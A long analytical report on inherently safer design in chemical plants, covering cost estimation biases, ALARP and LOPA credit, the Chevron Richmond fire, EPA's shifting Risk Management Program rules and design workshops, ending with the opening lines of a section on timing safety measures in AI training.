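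Organisations that had a protocol still reported difficulties. One chemical company trained its engineers in inherently safer design and had them compare alternatives when they modified a plant, but complained of a lack of expertise. The consultant described some evaluations as "very superficial". The survey identified obstacles, but it had too few replies to show how common they are. Rayner Brown notes that some of these obstacles match those in a 2003 review by Khan and Amyotte and a 2018 study of Iran by Jafari and colleagues.

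### Which obstacles recur

The table shows where each of the main obstacles appears. It includes opinions and individual replies as well as survey results.

| Obstacle | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Cost or schedule | Kletz; Gupta and Edwards; Edwards and colleagues; Rayner Brown |
| Preference for proven designs | Kletz; Gupta and Edwards; Ellis; Rayner Brown |
| Lack of knowledge | Mansfield and Cassidy; Ashford and Zwetsloot; Ellis; Rayner Brown |
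| Lack of suitable methods | Mansfield and Cassidy; Gupta and Edwards; Ellis |
| Plant already built | Ashford and Zwetsloot; Rayner Brown |
| Outside approval of a particular process | Edwards, on drugs; Rayner Brown, on aerospace |
| No legal requirement as the most common reason | Gupta and Edwards only |
| No central budget for a first unit | Kletz only |

The agreement on cost, knowledge and proven designs is weaker evidence because the sources are not independent. Edwards worked on the 2002 survey and was lead author of the 2015 paper. Most of the researchers also advocated inherently safer design and may have been quicker to see a company's refusal as timid than as reasonable.

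A bigger weakness is that the surveys mostly reached safety specialists. Chemists, project managers and directors make many of the important decisions at the concept stage, but few of them explained their own choices. A safety specialist might say that a project manager cared only about the schedule, while the manager might say that nobody had proposed a workable alternative. Except for the trials in the three European firms, the studies collected opinions rather than following particular decisions. A stronger study would compare projects that adopted a safer design with similar projects that considered one but rejected it.

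The best-supported claim is that many companies did not look for safer designs early enough. The HSE interviews, the later European interviews and Grossel's letter all support it, and the profitable options that Hoogovens had overlooked suggest that this failure cost money. But in the cases of Higee and the chlorine tank, companies seem to have known about a safer design and still decided against it, so earlier reviews alone would not have been enough.

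### Why HAZOP spread faster

Engineers developed HAZOP and quantitative risk assessment at about the same time as Kletz developed his ideas, and both methods became routine. Mansfield and Cassidy suggest that this may be because each is a procedure as well as a concept. A company can plan a procedure, staff it and work out its cost.

The early HAZOP of ICI's phenol plant took about 50 days of meetings. That was expensive, but a manager could put a similar study into the next project's schedule and budget. A HAZOP ends when the team has gone through all the diagrams, and a quantitative risk assessment ends with a number that the company can compare with a limit. It is much harder to say how long chemists should look for another process route before they conclude that none exists.

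A HAZOP team often recommends adding an alarm or a valve, which leaves most of the design unchanged, while a search for an inherently safer process may send the project back to the laboratory. A manager with a deadline might therefore prefer a HAZOP even if both reviews took the same number of days.

Regulators also find it easier to require a procedure. Ellis notes that American process safety rules require companies to analyse their hazards but do not specifically require inherently safer design. An inspector can ask to see a HAZOP report, but has to question the designers' judgement to decide whether they should have chosen a different process. Hendershot, an advocate of inherently safer design, raised this problem in 2003, when Congress was considering chemical security bills. Edwards quotes him as saying that he wanted engineers to think about inherent safety at every level, but was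 not sure he wanted regulators "second guessing" his equipment layout or control panel.

The lack of a procedure does not seem to have been the only obstacle. The European INSIDE project published a toolkit for inherently safer design in 1997, but Ellis still described low acceptance 17 years later. Part of the reason may be that companies abandon many projects. Edwards points out that they evaluate many ideas, take only a few to production and spend little on each until it looks feasible. A company that builds one plant for every ten ideas would have to pay for ten early safety reviews for each HAZOP.

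## How cost estimates and risk assessments treat safer designs

Before a company builds a plant, its staff estimate what it will cost and, usually later, how much risk it will pose. Both estimates rely on experience with conventional plants, which depend heavily on add-on protection. As a result, an inherently safer design can look more expensive than it is, and its main safety advantage may never appear as a number. But the estimates can also be right, and some of the designs companies rejected were probably poor choices.

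### Cost estimates based on older plants

According to Edwards, estimators first estimate a plant's capital cost using simple correlations from existing plants, based on features such as capacity and the temperature and pressure of the main reaction. Later they make a factored estimate, in which they price each major piece of equipment from historical data and multiply that price by a factor to cover everything around it, such as pipes, instruments and safety systems. Suppliers' quotations arrive only after the company has approved the project, and estimators still use factors for the smaller items.

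The factors used in cost estimates come from plants with a normal amount of add-on protection. An inherently safer plant may need less, but an estimator who applies the usual factor still includes the cost of the full amount.

Here is an example with invented numbers. The main equipment of a conventional plant costs £10 million, and multiplying that by the usual factor of 4 gives £40 million for the whole plant. A fifth of that, £8 million, pays for add-on protection. Without it, the factor would be 3.2. A safer alternative has slightly more expensive main equipment, at £10.5 million, but needs only £2 million of protection.

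conventional plant: £10 million × 4 = £40 million

safer plant, factored estimate: £10.5 million × 4 = £42 million

safer plant, protection priced separately: (£10.5 million × 3.2) + £2 million = £35.6 million

The factored estimate makes the safer plant look £2 million more expensive than the conventional one, when it would really be £4.4 million cheaper.

The error then carries over into the running costs, because estimators usually calculate maintenance and insurance as a fraction of capital cost. Suppose these come to 4% of capital a year, and either plant would earn £6.4 million a year before paying them.

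| | Capital cost | Maintenance and insurance | Annual profit | Return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional plant | £40.0m | £1.60m | £4.80m | 12.0% |
| Safer plant, factored estimate | £42.0m | £1.68m | £4.72m | 11.2% |
| Safer plant, protection priced separately | £35.6m | £1.42m | £4.98m | 14.0% |

A manager who saw only the first two rows would choose the conventional plant.

Ordinary estimates reflect some advantages of safer designs. Smaller vessels cost less, which lowers the total. Raw materials are usually the largest running cost, and estimators calculate them from the process itself, so a better reactor yield lowers the estimate. The cost of protection is harder to correct because someone has to price it separately for each design, and early studies have little time or money for that. Edwards adds that estimators are cautious and do not want to spend unbudgeted hours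 on a novel plant that might not work.

### Are safer plants really cheaper?

The possible saving depends on how much protection costs. Industry insiders told Edwards that equipment for safety, health and the environment makes up 10% to 50% of the capital cost of a conventional plant. Suppose that the safer plant's main equipment cost 15% more than the conventional plant's, instead of 5%, and that it still needed a quarter as much protection. The safer plant would then be £1.2 million cheaper if protection made up 20% of the conventional plant's cost, but £2.4 million more expensive if protection made up 10%.

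The company also has to be able to leave the protection out. Edwards mentions pressure regulations that require a relief valve even on a vessel strong enough to withstand the highest foreseeable pressure. Dalzell and Willing, who worked for the oil company BP Amoco, thought the savings from having fewer safety systems could exceed the added cost of stronger and more reliable equipment. They thought the main obstacle was that regulators and the public believed every existing safety feature would still be necessary. Where the rules do require the old protection, the usual factor is roughly right, and the company pays for both the safer design and the protection.

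Factored estimates can make a safer design look cheaper than it is. If a compact new device costs half as much as the column it replaces, the estimator's allowance for pipes and instruments also halves, even though the device may need just as many of them.

Edwards argues that safer plants ought to be cheaper because they are simpler and run under milder conditions, but he concedes that plant data had not confirmed this. He knew of no published case with figures showing that an inherently safer design had saved money or time, which he blamed on commercial confidentiality. He relies instead on insiders' claims of 10% less maintenance, 20% less downtime and payback in under two years. He also cites a continuous reactor that makes three times as much product as a stirred tank holding 65,000 times as much material. The entire continuous plant supposedly costs less than half as much as the tank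 alone. The figures for this example come from a company that specialises in such equipment.

Confidentiality explains why outsiders have not seen the savings, but not why a company that had measured large savings at one plant would not build more like it. Kletz's account of Higee partly answers this, since the first project there would have borne the risk for all the others. Alternatively, the savings may often have been small or absent.

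Edwards and colleagues later gave examples in which the safer option cost more to build. Pipes and vessels that can hold the highest possible pressure are heavier and more expensive, though they remove the need for relief valves. In one offshore project, a separate platform linked by a bridge cost more than adding equipment to the existing platform. Edwards accepted that safer designs could raise or lower capital costs, and expected the savings to come over a plant's lifetime. Without data from working plants, a manager could reasonably doubt those savings.

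### The same hazard before and after construction

An ALARP assessment compares the cost of a safety measure with the harm it would prevent. Suppose that an accident could kill 50 people, that analysts put its frequency at 1 in 100,000 a year, and that the plant will run for 30 years. The expected number of deaths is:

50 × 0.00001 × 30 = 0.015

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, and a cost becomes grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, the company has to spend up to:

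0.015 × £2 million × 10 = £300,000

Now suppose that a different process route would remove the hazard, and that changing to it costs £200,000 at the concept stage but £20 million as a retrofit. The company is legally required to make the change at the concept stage but can lawfully refuse once the plant is built, even though the danger is the same.

Refusing the retrofit is reasonable, because it would cost about £1.3 billion for each expected death it prevented, and the same money could save many more lives elsewhere. The failure comes earlier, if nobody considers the £200,000 change while it is still available. Edwards makes this complaint about British regulation, which focuses on working plants. By the time an operator has to justify the design, the development money has been spent. The operator can then show that the cost of a redesign would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction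 in risk, and the existing measures count as ALARP.

Companies tend to assess risks late because the assessment needs details of the design. Stephens and Round (2017), in *Integrating ALARP and Inherent Safety into Fast-Track Design*, give the example of a fluid for carrying waste heat, which could be steam, pressurised water, an oil or a glycol. These differ in pressure, toxicity and flammability, but the usual assessment needs a detailed process design, which engineers can't produce until they have chosen the fluid. Even then, analysts may overlook the fluid's hazards because the fire and explosion risks elsewhere in the plant are so much larger.

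### How firm are the numbers?

The £2 million in the example is close to the current official figure. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the average cost to society of a fatal injury at work at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. Of this, £1,694,000 represents the loss of life itself, and the rest is mostly lost production and other financial costs. Using this value raises the spending limit from £300,000 to about £340,000.

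The factor of ten is much less certain. HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion becomes gross, and the courts have given no authoritative guidance on what to take into account. As a starting point, HSE's nuclear inspectors used factors of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. A since-withdrawn HSE note to inspectors of major-hazard sites suggested at least 10 for risks on the edge of being unacceptable, but only 1 or 2 for risks close to negligible. With a factor of 3, the limit in the example would be £90,000, and even the concept-stage change would fail the test. HSE is reviewing its 2001 guidelines on ALARP, but does not intend to change the principles of its framework for judging how much risk is tolerable.

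Discounting also lowers the limit, because the plant's benefits are spread over 30 years. HSE's effective discount rate for safety benefits is 1.5% a year, which reduces the limit from £300,000 to about £240,000. The early change still passes at that rate. At the ordinary Treasury rate of 3.5%, the limit would be about £184,000 and the change would fail.

The biggest uncertainty is the frequency of the accident. If it is really 100 times higher, at 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected number of deaths is 1.5 and the limit is £30 million, so the £20 million retrofit passes. The risk might also count as intolerable, in which case the operator has to reduce it almost regardless of cost, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn document on Britain's major-hazard regulations.

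The retrofit passes only if the true frequency is at least about 1 in 1,500 a year, nearly 70 times the estimate. An error that large is possible, since HSE warned inspectors in a note that frequency estimates could be uncertain by an order of magnitude or more. But a tenfold error would raise the limit only to £3 million. The estimate could also be too high. If the true frequency is 1 in 200,000 a year, the limit falls to £150,000 and the concept-stage change fails.

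HSE expects companies to check whether different assumptions change the result, and it does not accept a cost-benefit calculation as the only argument or as a reason to fall below good practice. The withdrawn note also told inspectors to expect companies to take measures that looked reasonable at first sight whenever the uncertainty was large or the worst accident very severe. These rules favour safer options more than the calculation does, but only if somebody proposes them in time.

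A mistake in the cost estimate can also affect the ALARP result. HSE subtracts a company's own savings from the cost of a measure. In the earlier example, the safer plant would save £4.4 million, so the company would have no cost to weigh against the benefit. But the factored estimate shows an extra cost of £2 million, well above a £300,000 limit.

### Credit in layer-of-protection analysis

Many companies judge individual accident scenarios with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified risk calculation. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the event that starts the accident by each independent barrier's probability of failing when needed. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, say the result should be right to within about an order of magnitude if the analyst follows the rules. Bridges and Dowell are two of the method's originators.

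Suppose that a control fault raises the pressure in a vessel once every ten years. Operators fail to respond to the alarm one time in ten, and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred. The expected frequency of an accident is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

If the company's limit is 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000, it needs another tenfold reduction. An automatic shutdown system that fails at most one time in ten would provide it, and the calculation would show exactly how much the system contributed.

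The designers could instead make the vessel strong enough to hold the highest possible pressure. That removes the scenario, so the analyst leaves it off the worksheet. An engineer who has to justify the cost of the stronger vessel then has no figure to cite, unless someone has kept the old scenario for comparison. This may be part of what Rayner Brown's respondent meant when complaining about the lack of credit for inherently safer features.

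LOPA is also a pass-or-fail test, so a design that eliminates a scenario scores no better than one with enough barriers to bring the scenario below the limit. Dalzell and Willing describe the same tendency in offshore engineering, where people widely agreed that prevention was better than cure, but investment still went into control and mitigation because their benefits were easier to quantify.

Other practitioners say that the method can give credit for inherent features. Hendershot argued in a 2011 conference abstract that a safer design can be credited with lowering the frequency of the initiating event. In the example, a simpler control arrangement that failed once a century instead of once a decade would get the same tenfold reduction as the shutdown system. A smaller inventory can get credit for making the consequences less severe, which usually means a less demanding limit. A company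 that eliminates a scenario also doesn't have to buy, test and maintain the barriers against it.

*Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, a post on an automation forum, describes companies that assume some scenarios cannot happen because of inherently safer design, and suggests that others handle design features differently. Edwards and colleagues point to IEC 61511, an international standard for automatic safety systems. Under the standard, if an analysis calls for a system of the highest reliability class, the company is to consider changing the process or adding other layers of protection.

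Stephens and Round tried a more direct form of credit on an oil and gas project. Under their procedure, engineers who chose the inherently safest option did not have to make a further ALARP case for it. Only 11% of the decisions on the project's ALARP register needed a detailed assessment. Such an exemption gives busy engineers a reason to prefer the safer option, even though it produces no risk figure.

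The credit for removing an accident scenario is easiest to see when a company compares two whole designs. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) can be used for this comparison, but teams mostly use it to decide whether a single design needs more barriers, and by then the alternative design is usually no longer an option.

### Barriers that earn too much credit

Bridges and colleagues say that analysts often take a barrier's failure probability from a published list without checking that their own equipment performs that well. For example, several companies found that relief valves themselves failed 0.1% to 2% of the time, but that 1% to 4% of the time someone had cut off the relief valve by leaving a nearby block valve closed, even though the block valve was tagged as open. The committee behind an industry handbook therefore decided that a relief valve with block valves should count as failing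 one time in ten, unless the site could prove otherwise or installed better safeguards. In the example above, that would raise the accident frequency to 0.001 a year, 100 times the company's limit instead of ten times.

Automatic shutdown systems have a similar problem. The usual calculation covers only the instruments and ignores the chance that someone has left the system switched off for maintenance. Bridges and colleagues say that including this chance can move a system from the third reliability class to the first, raising its estimated probability of failure roughly a hundredfold. A stronger vessel avoids these errors, so a comparison using the listed values favours add-on protection.

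Analysts can also be too pessimistic about the plant itself. Some assume that a vessel will burst as soon as the pressure passes the relief valve's setting, although manufacturers test vessels at 130% or 150% of that pressure. Bridges and colleagues do not expect a catastrophic rupture below 300% or 400% of the maximum working pressure. Analysts who make this assumption overlook the safety that the vessel's strength provides and may recommend barriers that the plant doesn't need.

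Sometimes an inherently safer feature deserves little credit. Dalzell and Willing warn that less than 500 kg of hydrocarbons can cause a major explosion, so a smaller inventory may still be enough for a disaster. They prefer a plant with a larger inventory that is fundamentally less likely to leak. Hendershot, in *A New Spin on Safety*, compares a 20-cubic-metre nitration reactor with one of half a cubic metre. The smaller reactor has far less material to release, but if its organic feed stopped while the nitric acid kept flowing, the mixture would become unstable in about three minutes.

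Hendershot thinks quantitative risk assessment could probably settle the choice of reactor, because the main danger in both cases is fire and explosion. It is less able to settle the choice in his other example, a plant that can receive chlorine in one 90-ton rail car or in 90 one-ton cylinders. The cylinders would be safer for people in a town a couple of miles away, but the rail car would be safer for the operators because they would connect it only once. A calculation can estimate both risks, but someone still has to decide how to weigh one group's safety against the other's.

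### Two cases of lock-in

Even an accurate appraisal can favour the more dangerous design if changing it would take too long. The contract manufacturer that rebuilt its chlorine tank after a release did so to restart quickly, not to protect an investment in working equipment. Delay counts as a cost under ALARP. Suppose, with invented figures, that each month without production cost £1 million and that equipment to generate chlorine on site took four months longer to install. The safer choice would then cost an extra £4 million, before any difference in equipment prices.

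However, a site that has just had a major release has good reason to raise its estimate of how often releases will happen. As the ALARP example shows, a higher frequency can justify a much more expensive measure. Edwards does not report whether the company made such a calculation. Once the company had rebuilt the tank, on-site generation became a retrofit, and its full cost had to be justified against a system that already worked. DuPont could not return to its old arrangement so quickly after Bhopal, because it had lost its supply of methyl isocyanate.

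Drug approval has a similar effect because it ties the company to the process it chose for small trial batches, when the hazard may also have been small. Suppose a drug earns £100 million a year while the patent lasts. A safer process would save £1 million a year for ten years, but getting it approved would delay the launch by six months. The company would lose £50 million to save £10 million.

The company could develop the safer process before the trials, but many candidate drugs never reach the market. If one in ten succeeds and the early work costs £1 million per candidate, the company spends £10 million for every drug it launches. With these invented numbers it would just break even, so the decision would depend on the value of the added safety. Edwards says early appraisals are mostly about whether the company can make the product and whether the plant will be profitable.

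## What design reviews achieved at new and existing plants

Some governments require companies to look for safer designs even when the companies' own appraisals give them no reason to. Because these rules apply only in some places, they are a kind of natural experiment. Engineers can point to particular designs that changed after a review, but the places with compulsory reviews have too few plants and accidents to show whether the reviews made people safer.

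### Rules in New Jersey and California

Contra Costa County, California, has several oil refineries and has enforced an Industrial Safety Ordinance since 1999. New Jersey regulates its most dangerous chemical plants under the Toxic Catastrophe Prevention Act. According to the National Research Council, both laws require companies to consider inherently safer processes, as defined by the Center for Chemical Process Safety.

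The county expects companies to adopt safer systems to the greatest extent feasible, whereas New Jersey asks only for a review and the company's reasons for rejecting any option. Under either rule, the company makes the first judgement about what is feasible. The owner of a working plant can often show honestly that a new process route is not feasible, much as a British operator can under ALARP.

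A California rule that took effect in October 2017 requires refiners to work through the hierarchy of controls for existing processes as well as new ones, and to give preference to inherent measures. The state wrote the rule after a fire at a Contra Costa County refinery where inherent safety reviews were already compulsory.

### The Chevron fire

On 6 August 2012 a pipe ruptured at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, a city with its own version of the county ordinance. According to Ellis, flammable vapour covered 19 people, who narrowly escaped before it ignited. About 15,000 people in the surrounding area later sought medical treatment.

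The pipe was made of carbon steel. Sulphur compounds in hot oil gradually eat away this kind of steel, a process called sulfidation corrosion, and steel with more chromium resists it much better. Ellis reports that Chevron knew about the problem and the need for better steel, but that the team analysing the unit's hazards had not recognised the danger. The Chemical Safety Board found no thorough, documented analysis of the proposed safer options. In a passage that Edwards and colleagues quote, the Board also criticised Chevron for not applying inherently safer technology regularly or rigorously during hazard analyses, reviews of modifications or planned shutdowns.

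A maintenance crew could have removed this hazard without a new process by fitting better pipe during a planned shutdown, almost certainly for much less than the fire cost. Richmond therefore illustrates how little a legal duty to consider safer designs achieves if reviewers overlook the hazard, and is a poor example of lock-in.

### Too few accidents to count

In 2019 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found that accident rates in places with the local rules were no lower than the national rate, and it cited this when it repealed a similar federal requirement. By 2022 it had decided that the comparison meant little, partly because of comments from New Jersey's environment department. The state had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to withdraw most of a later federal requirement, still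 describes the data from New Jersey and Contra Costa as too limited to judge the rules by.

A rough calculation illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that a state averages two accidents a year and that a new rule halves the number. It would expect 20 accidents in the ten years before the rule and 10 in the ten years after. Such counts also vary by chance, and the standard error of the difference is about:

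√(20 + 10) ≈ 5.5

The drop of 10 is 1.8 standard errors, slightly less than the 2 or so that statisticians usually look for. Even after 20 years of records, the effect of a rule that halved the number of accidents could be mistaken for luck.

A comparison of accidents before and after a rule would also need a control group. Reportable accidents fell 45% nationally, from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, although no company yet had to comply with a federal requirement to analyse safer alternatives. A state that introduced its own rule in 2014 might have credited the rule with the national decline. Comparing accident rates between places could instead hide a rule's benefit. Local governments probably adopt these rules because they have unusually dangerous plants nearby, so even a rate equal to the national one could be a real improvement.

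Accident counts are a crude measure of inherent safety. A plant that cuts its stock of a toxic gas by 90% may have as many small leaks as before, even though the largest possible release is now much smaller.

Contra Costa's annual reports are more useful as a source of ideas. Rayner Brown searched them for inherently safer measures that engineers could consider elsewhere. She then tried out her method on a spill of oleum, a very strong form of sulphuric acid, at a Chemtrade plant in the county. The county's checklist of inherently safer systems helped identify corrective actions there, but only after the accident.

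### The federal requirement

EPA's Risk Management Program applies to plants that hold more than a set quantity of certain toxic or flammable substances, and it covered about 11,500 plants in 2023. When EPA wrote the rules in 1996, some commenters wanted it to make companies analyse alternative technologies, but it refused. *Apply Inherently Safer Design Concepts to Existing Facilities* (Santo, Rose and colleagues, 2023) quotes EPA's explanation that hazard analysis teams already suggested safer alternatives regularly, and that requiring a search for them would bring no additional benefit. In the British interviews of the early 1990s, safety studies mostly looked for hazards to control, which suggests that EPA was optimistic.

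The agency has since reversed itself repeatedly, each time after a change of president. In January 2017 it required refineries, chemical plants and paper mills to analyse safer alternatives, and in December 2019 it repealed the requirement. In March 2024 it introduced a stricter version for refineries and chemical plants, with a compliance date of 10 May 2027. In February 2026 it proposed to repeal most of that version.

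The 2024 rule has three steps, all of which apply only to processes in the program's strictest class.

| Step | 2024 rule | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Look for safer alternatives | All refineries and chemical plants | New processes only, in any industry |
| Assess whether inherently safer options are practicable | Refineries and chemical plants that are within a mile of another one, use hydrogen fluoride to make petrol components, or have had a reportable accident since their last hazard analysis | No requirement |
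| Adopt at least one measure | The same group | No requirement |

A company can comply with the last step of the 2024 rule without removing any hazard. It can instead use a passive measure, such as a wall around a tank, or a combination of alarms and procedures that gives equal protection.

As of August 2026, the repeal was still a proposal, and the Office of Management and Budget listed it at that stage. *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), an update from the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the comment period closed in May with about 31,000 comments and that a final rule was expected late in the year. Until EPA issues a final rule, the existing requirements remain in force. Spencer Fane suggests that companies that have already invested in meeting the 2024 rule may want to reconsider future capital spending. Others may wait, since a requirement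 that has already disappeared once gives them little reason to start an expensive redesign.

### Is the 2024 rule worth its cost?

EPA bases its case for repeal mainly on cost. It estimates that the group of plants covered by all three steps, 662 of them in 2023, would spend $208.9 million a year on the reviews and the resulting measures, or about $316,000 each. Accidents at such plants cost an average of $277.6 million a year between 2014 and 2023. To pay for itself, the rule would have to prevent:

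$208.9 million / $277.6 million ≈ 75% of accident costs

EPA knows of no data to suggest that the rule would prevent even half.

This is a serious objection, but the calculation leaves out harm that the agency could not price. It also relies on ten years in which the United States had nothing like Bhopal. If these plants could expect a $10 billion disaster once a century, the expected cost of accidents would rise by $100 million a year and the required share would fall from 75% to about 55%. The rule would still have to be very effective, but much of the benefit of limiting the worst possible release could come from accidents so rare that ten years of records would probably not include one.

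EPA also argues that most of these plants already manage their risks well, and estimates that at least 72% of them had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023. That record is reassuring about frequent, minor accidents, but it is almost no evidence about a disaster that strikes a plant once in a thousand years, because nearly every plant would go five years without one, however large its stocks of hazardous chemicals.

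The agency correctly adds that most accidents affecting people or property off the site happened at plants outside the group. But the group had 27% of these accidents (91 of 335) while making up only 6% of all plants in the program. That figure gives only limited support to the rule, because having an accident is one of the ways into the group, so its members were bound to have a worse record than other plants. In 2023, the group accounted for 35 of the 37 accidents at all refineries and chemical plants in the strictest class.

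EPA based the rule on case studies, its own technical judgement and the views of the Chemical Safety Board. It wanted companies to change dangerous processes before an accident led to enforcement. The 2026 proposal would return to case-by-case enforcement. Inspectors would concentrate on plants that have had accidents and could seek safer technology as part of the remedy. This approach costs less and avoids burdening well-run plants, but it often means that the search for a safer design begins after an accident has caused harm.

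Campaigners emphasise how many people live near these plants. According to Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, more than 175 million Americans live under the threat of a chemical disaster. That number is a good reason to want effective rules, but it does not show whether this rule would be effective.

EPA's more technical objection is that a change can introduce new hazards, especially if it involves a different chemical or a major redesign. This has happened with refrigerants. But the 2024 rule lets companies choose among measures, so a company that finds a serious new hazard in one option can adopt another.

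### Reviews for new processes only

EPA wants to keep the part of the requirement that calls for an analysis of every new process in the strictest class, at an estimated cost of $8.8 million a year nationwide. To justify this, the agency cites the National Research Council's view that the best opportunity for inherently safer design comes early in the design of a process, and notes that it said much the same itself in 1995.

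The proposal would bring in industries that the 2024 rule left out, but it would not affect existing plants, which will operate for decades. The review might also come too late for some new plants. The proposal refers to the "design phase", and a company could plausibly hold its review during detailed engineering, when the team prepares its ordinary hazard analysis and the process route is already settled. Requiring the review before the company chooses a route would fit EPA's reasoning better.

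Under the proposal, companies would also report which kinds of safer design they considered, which they adopted, and whether they decided based on cost, technical difficulty or something else. Researchers should welcome these reports because they would cover actual decisions, whereas the surveys of industry mostly collected opinions from safety specialists. But EPA has asked for comments on dropping the analysis for new processes, and if it does so, it might never collect the data.

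### Workshops at the concept stage

Many companies review their designs even when the law doesn't require it. Granherne, a consultancy that designs oil and gas installations, holds workshops while its clients are still comparing concepts. Edwards and colleagues, who worked there, describe how the workshops affected two offshore projects.

An offshore project can't eliminate its main hazard, the oil and gas it produces, so Granherne concentrates on keeping people away from them. On Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform destroyed by explosions and fire in 1988, the living quarters were on top of the production equipment, and 167 people died. Edwards and colleagues believe most of them would have survived if the quarters had been on a separate platform linked by a bridge.

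One of Granherne's clients wanted more compressors to increase production from a gas field. It could put them on the existing platform, on a new platform linked to it by a bridge, or on shore. The compressors would have stood right beside the planned living quarters on the existing platform, and the workshop persuaded the client to abandon that layout. Compressing the gas on shore would generally have been safest, but the field would probably have needed offshore compressors later anyway. Granherne recommended the new platform, which cost more than using the existing one but left room for future development.

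The other project involved four concepts for a new platform in the North Sea. For each concept, the participants scored every important feature from 1 (very poor for inherent safety) to 5 (very good). They multiplied each score by a weight of 1, 3 or 5, depending on how severe and how frequent the danger was, and added up the results:

concept score = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + … + sₙwₙ

A feature with the top score and the top weight adds 25 points, and a poor feature of little importance may add only 1 or 2. These weights are as much a matter of judgement as those in Heikkilä's index. Edwards and colleagues accept this and warn against ranking concepts by small differences. The concept they judged safest placed the new living quarters on a platform used for utilities and water injection, away from most of the oil and gas.

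By a later workshop on the same project, some options were no longer available. The team noticed that a single accident could affect both bridges leading off one existing platform. The position of the new platform determined where the bridges landed, so the team could no longer move them and suggested better escape equipment instead, such as chutes and rafts. It could still propose removing the steps from the bridges, which would make it easier to leave in an emergency.

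Edwards and colleagues were describing their own firm's success and chose the two projects as examples. They do not report how many workshops changed nothing or whether the finished platforms had fewer accidents. A client that agrees to such a workshop may also care more about safety than most. Even so, the compressor project is better evidence than a survey answer because it involves a specific decision and the more dangerous layout the client gave up.

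Ellis, who wrote guidance on such workshops for Britain's Energy Institute, recommends them only for projects that meet certain criteria, which include large quantities of a hazardous substance new to the site, unfamiliar technology and previous accidents on similar projects. The team starts with a simple block diagram and asks what could go wrong in each block. In one of his examples, the vapour in a storage tank could mix with air and explode, so the team suggests a roof that floats on the liquid and leaves no space for vapour. Restricting workshops to these projects would help answer the objection that companies abandon most of their early ideas and so would pay for many reviews of plants they never build.

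### Small changes at working plants

Engineers at an existing plant usually can't choose its chemistry, but they can often make the plant simpler. Santo and colleagues at the consultancy AcuTech describe a plant where workers had reinstalled important safety valves backwards after testing them, because the flanges at the two ends were identical. The plant changed the flanges so that the valves would fit only one way round. In another example, operators starting up a process have to go up and down stairs three times to turn valves in the right order, and a mistake could be dangerous. Moving the valves reduces the three trips to one.

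Other changes replace materials or equipment. A stainless steel pipe costs more than a carbon steel one, but it resists corrosion and doesn't need painting, so it may be cheaper over its lifetime. Sealless pumps have no seals to leak, but they can overheat quickly if they run dry. These improvements are modest, but the choice of steel for a single pipe can matter a great deal, as it did at Richmond.

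Some late changes are large but don't affect the process. One refinery moved its control building and offices to a remote location and bought the land around the site as a buffer. The hazard remained, but fewer people were close to it. The Flixborough control room, where 18 people died, could in principle have been moved too.

Santo and colleagues apply the term "inherently safer" broadly, including to blast walls, which most engineers would call passive protection, and to a soundproof shed from which operators can watch noisy unloading. If a review counts measures like these, a company can report a long list of inherently safer changes while its main hazard stays the same. A regulator that wants to know whether reviews work would have to separate simplifications from reductions in stock and changes of chemistry.

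Few of their examples involve a change of chemistry. The clearest is that water treatment works can use bleach instead of chlorine gas. Even this may move some of the risk to the factory that makes the bleach, which needs more chlorine.

### Changing the chemistry late

Oil refineries are the hardest test for inherently safer design. Many use hydrogen fluoride as a catalyst in alkylation, a process that makes a high-octane component of petrol. According to EPA, hydrogen fluoride is lethal at 30 parts per million. Rayner Brown recounts that in June 2019 explosions in one of these alkylation units, at the Philadelphia Energy Solutions refinery, threw a fragment of about 17 tonnes across the Schuylkill River.

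Refineries have successfully used alternatives to hydrofluoric acid, including sulphuric acid, solid catalysts and ionic liquids, which are salts that stay liquid at fairly low temperatures. In 2021 Chevron and Honeywell announced the start-up of the first commercial unit to use ISOALKY, an ionic-liquid process. The change is therefore technically possible, but the estimates that EPA found for modifying or replacing an existing unit range from $50 million to $900 million, and few refiners would voluntarily spend an amount near the top of that range.

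EPA counted 43 refineries with these units in the strictest class. Between 2014 and 2023 they averaged 1.42 accidents and $31.8 million in accident costs each. Some of those costs were not connected with hydrogen fluoride. Six refineries accounted for 89% of the total. EPA concludes that most are managing the risk effectively. That may be right, but ten years of records cannot show whether most managed the risk well or all 43 ran a similar risk of a rare, very expensive accident and six were unlucky.

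The agency also worries that requiring refiners to adopt practicable measures would encourage them to leave the most expensive options out of their analyses, even if these were the most effective. This is plausible, since a refiner that must act on its findings has a reason to search less thoroughly. New Jersey's approach, which requires a review but not adoption, reduces that incentive, though it also allows refiners to change nothing after the review.

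Bayer CropScience eliminated a major hazard at a working plant. In 2011, two years after announcing a project to reduce its stock of methyl isocyanate at Institute, West Virginia, it decided to stop making the chemical there altogether. It did this by giving up products that depended on methyl isocyanate, rather than by finding a better process. One of these products was aldicarb, which Bayer had agreed with EPA in 2010 to phase out. The decision to stop selling the site's pesticides removed the main obstacle to replacing the process.

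DuPont kept making its insecticide at La Porte, but it too acted only after its old arrangement had broken down. A design review didn't prompt the change in either case. DuPont had its new process within six months, which suggests that companies regard some changes of chemistry as impractical mainly because the existing process still makes money.

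## Experiments on early and late safety measures in AI training

AI researchers can test when to introduce a safety measure by training several copies of a small language model, adding the measure at a different stage in each, and then trying to make each copy misbehave. Chemical engineers can't easily do the same, since nobody builds a plant several times to find out which version is safest. In the AI experiments, early measures often last longer, most clearly when the aim is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model. But the earliest possible start is not always best, and a small amount of training near the end can work almost as well as training that runs from the beginning.

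### How developers make a language model

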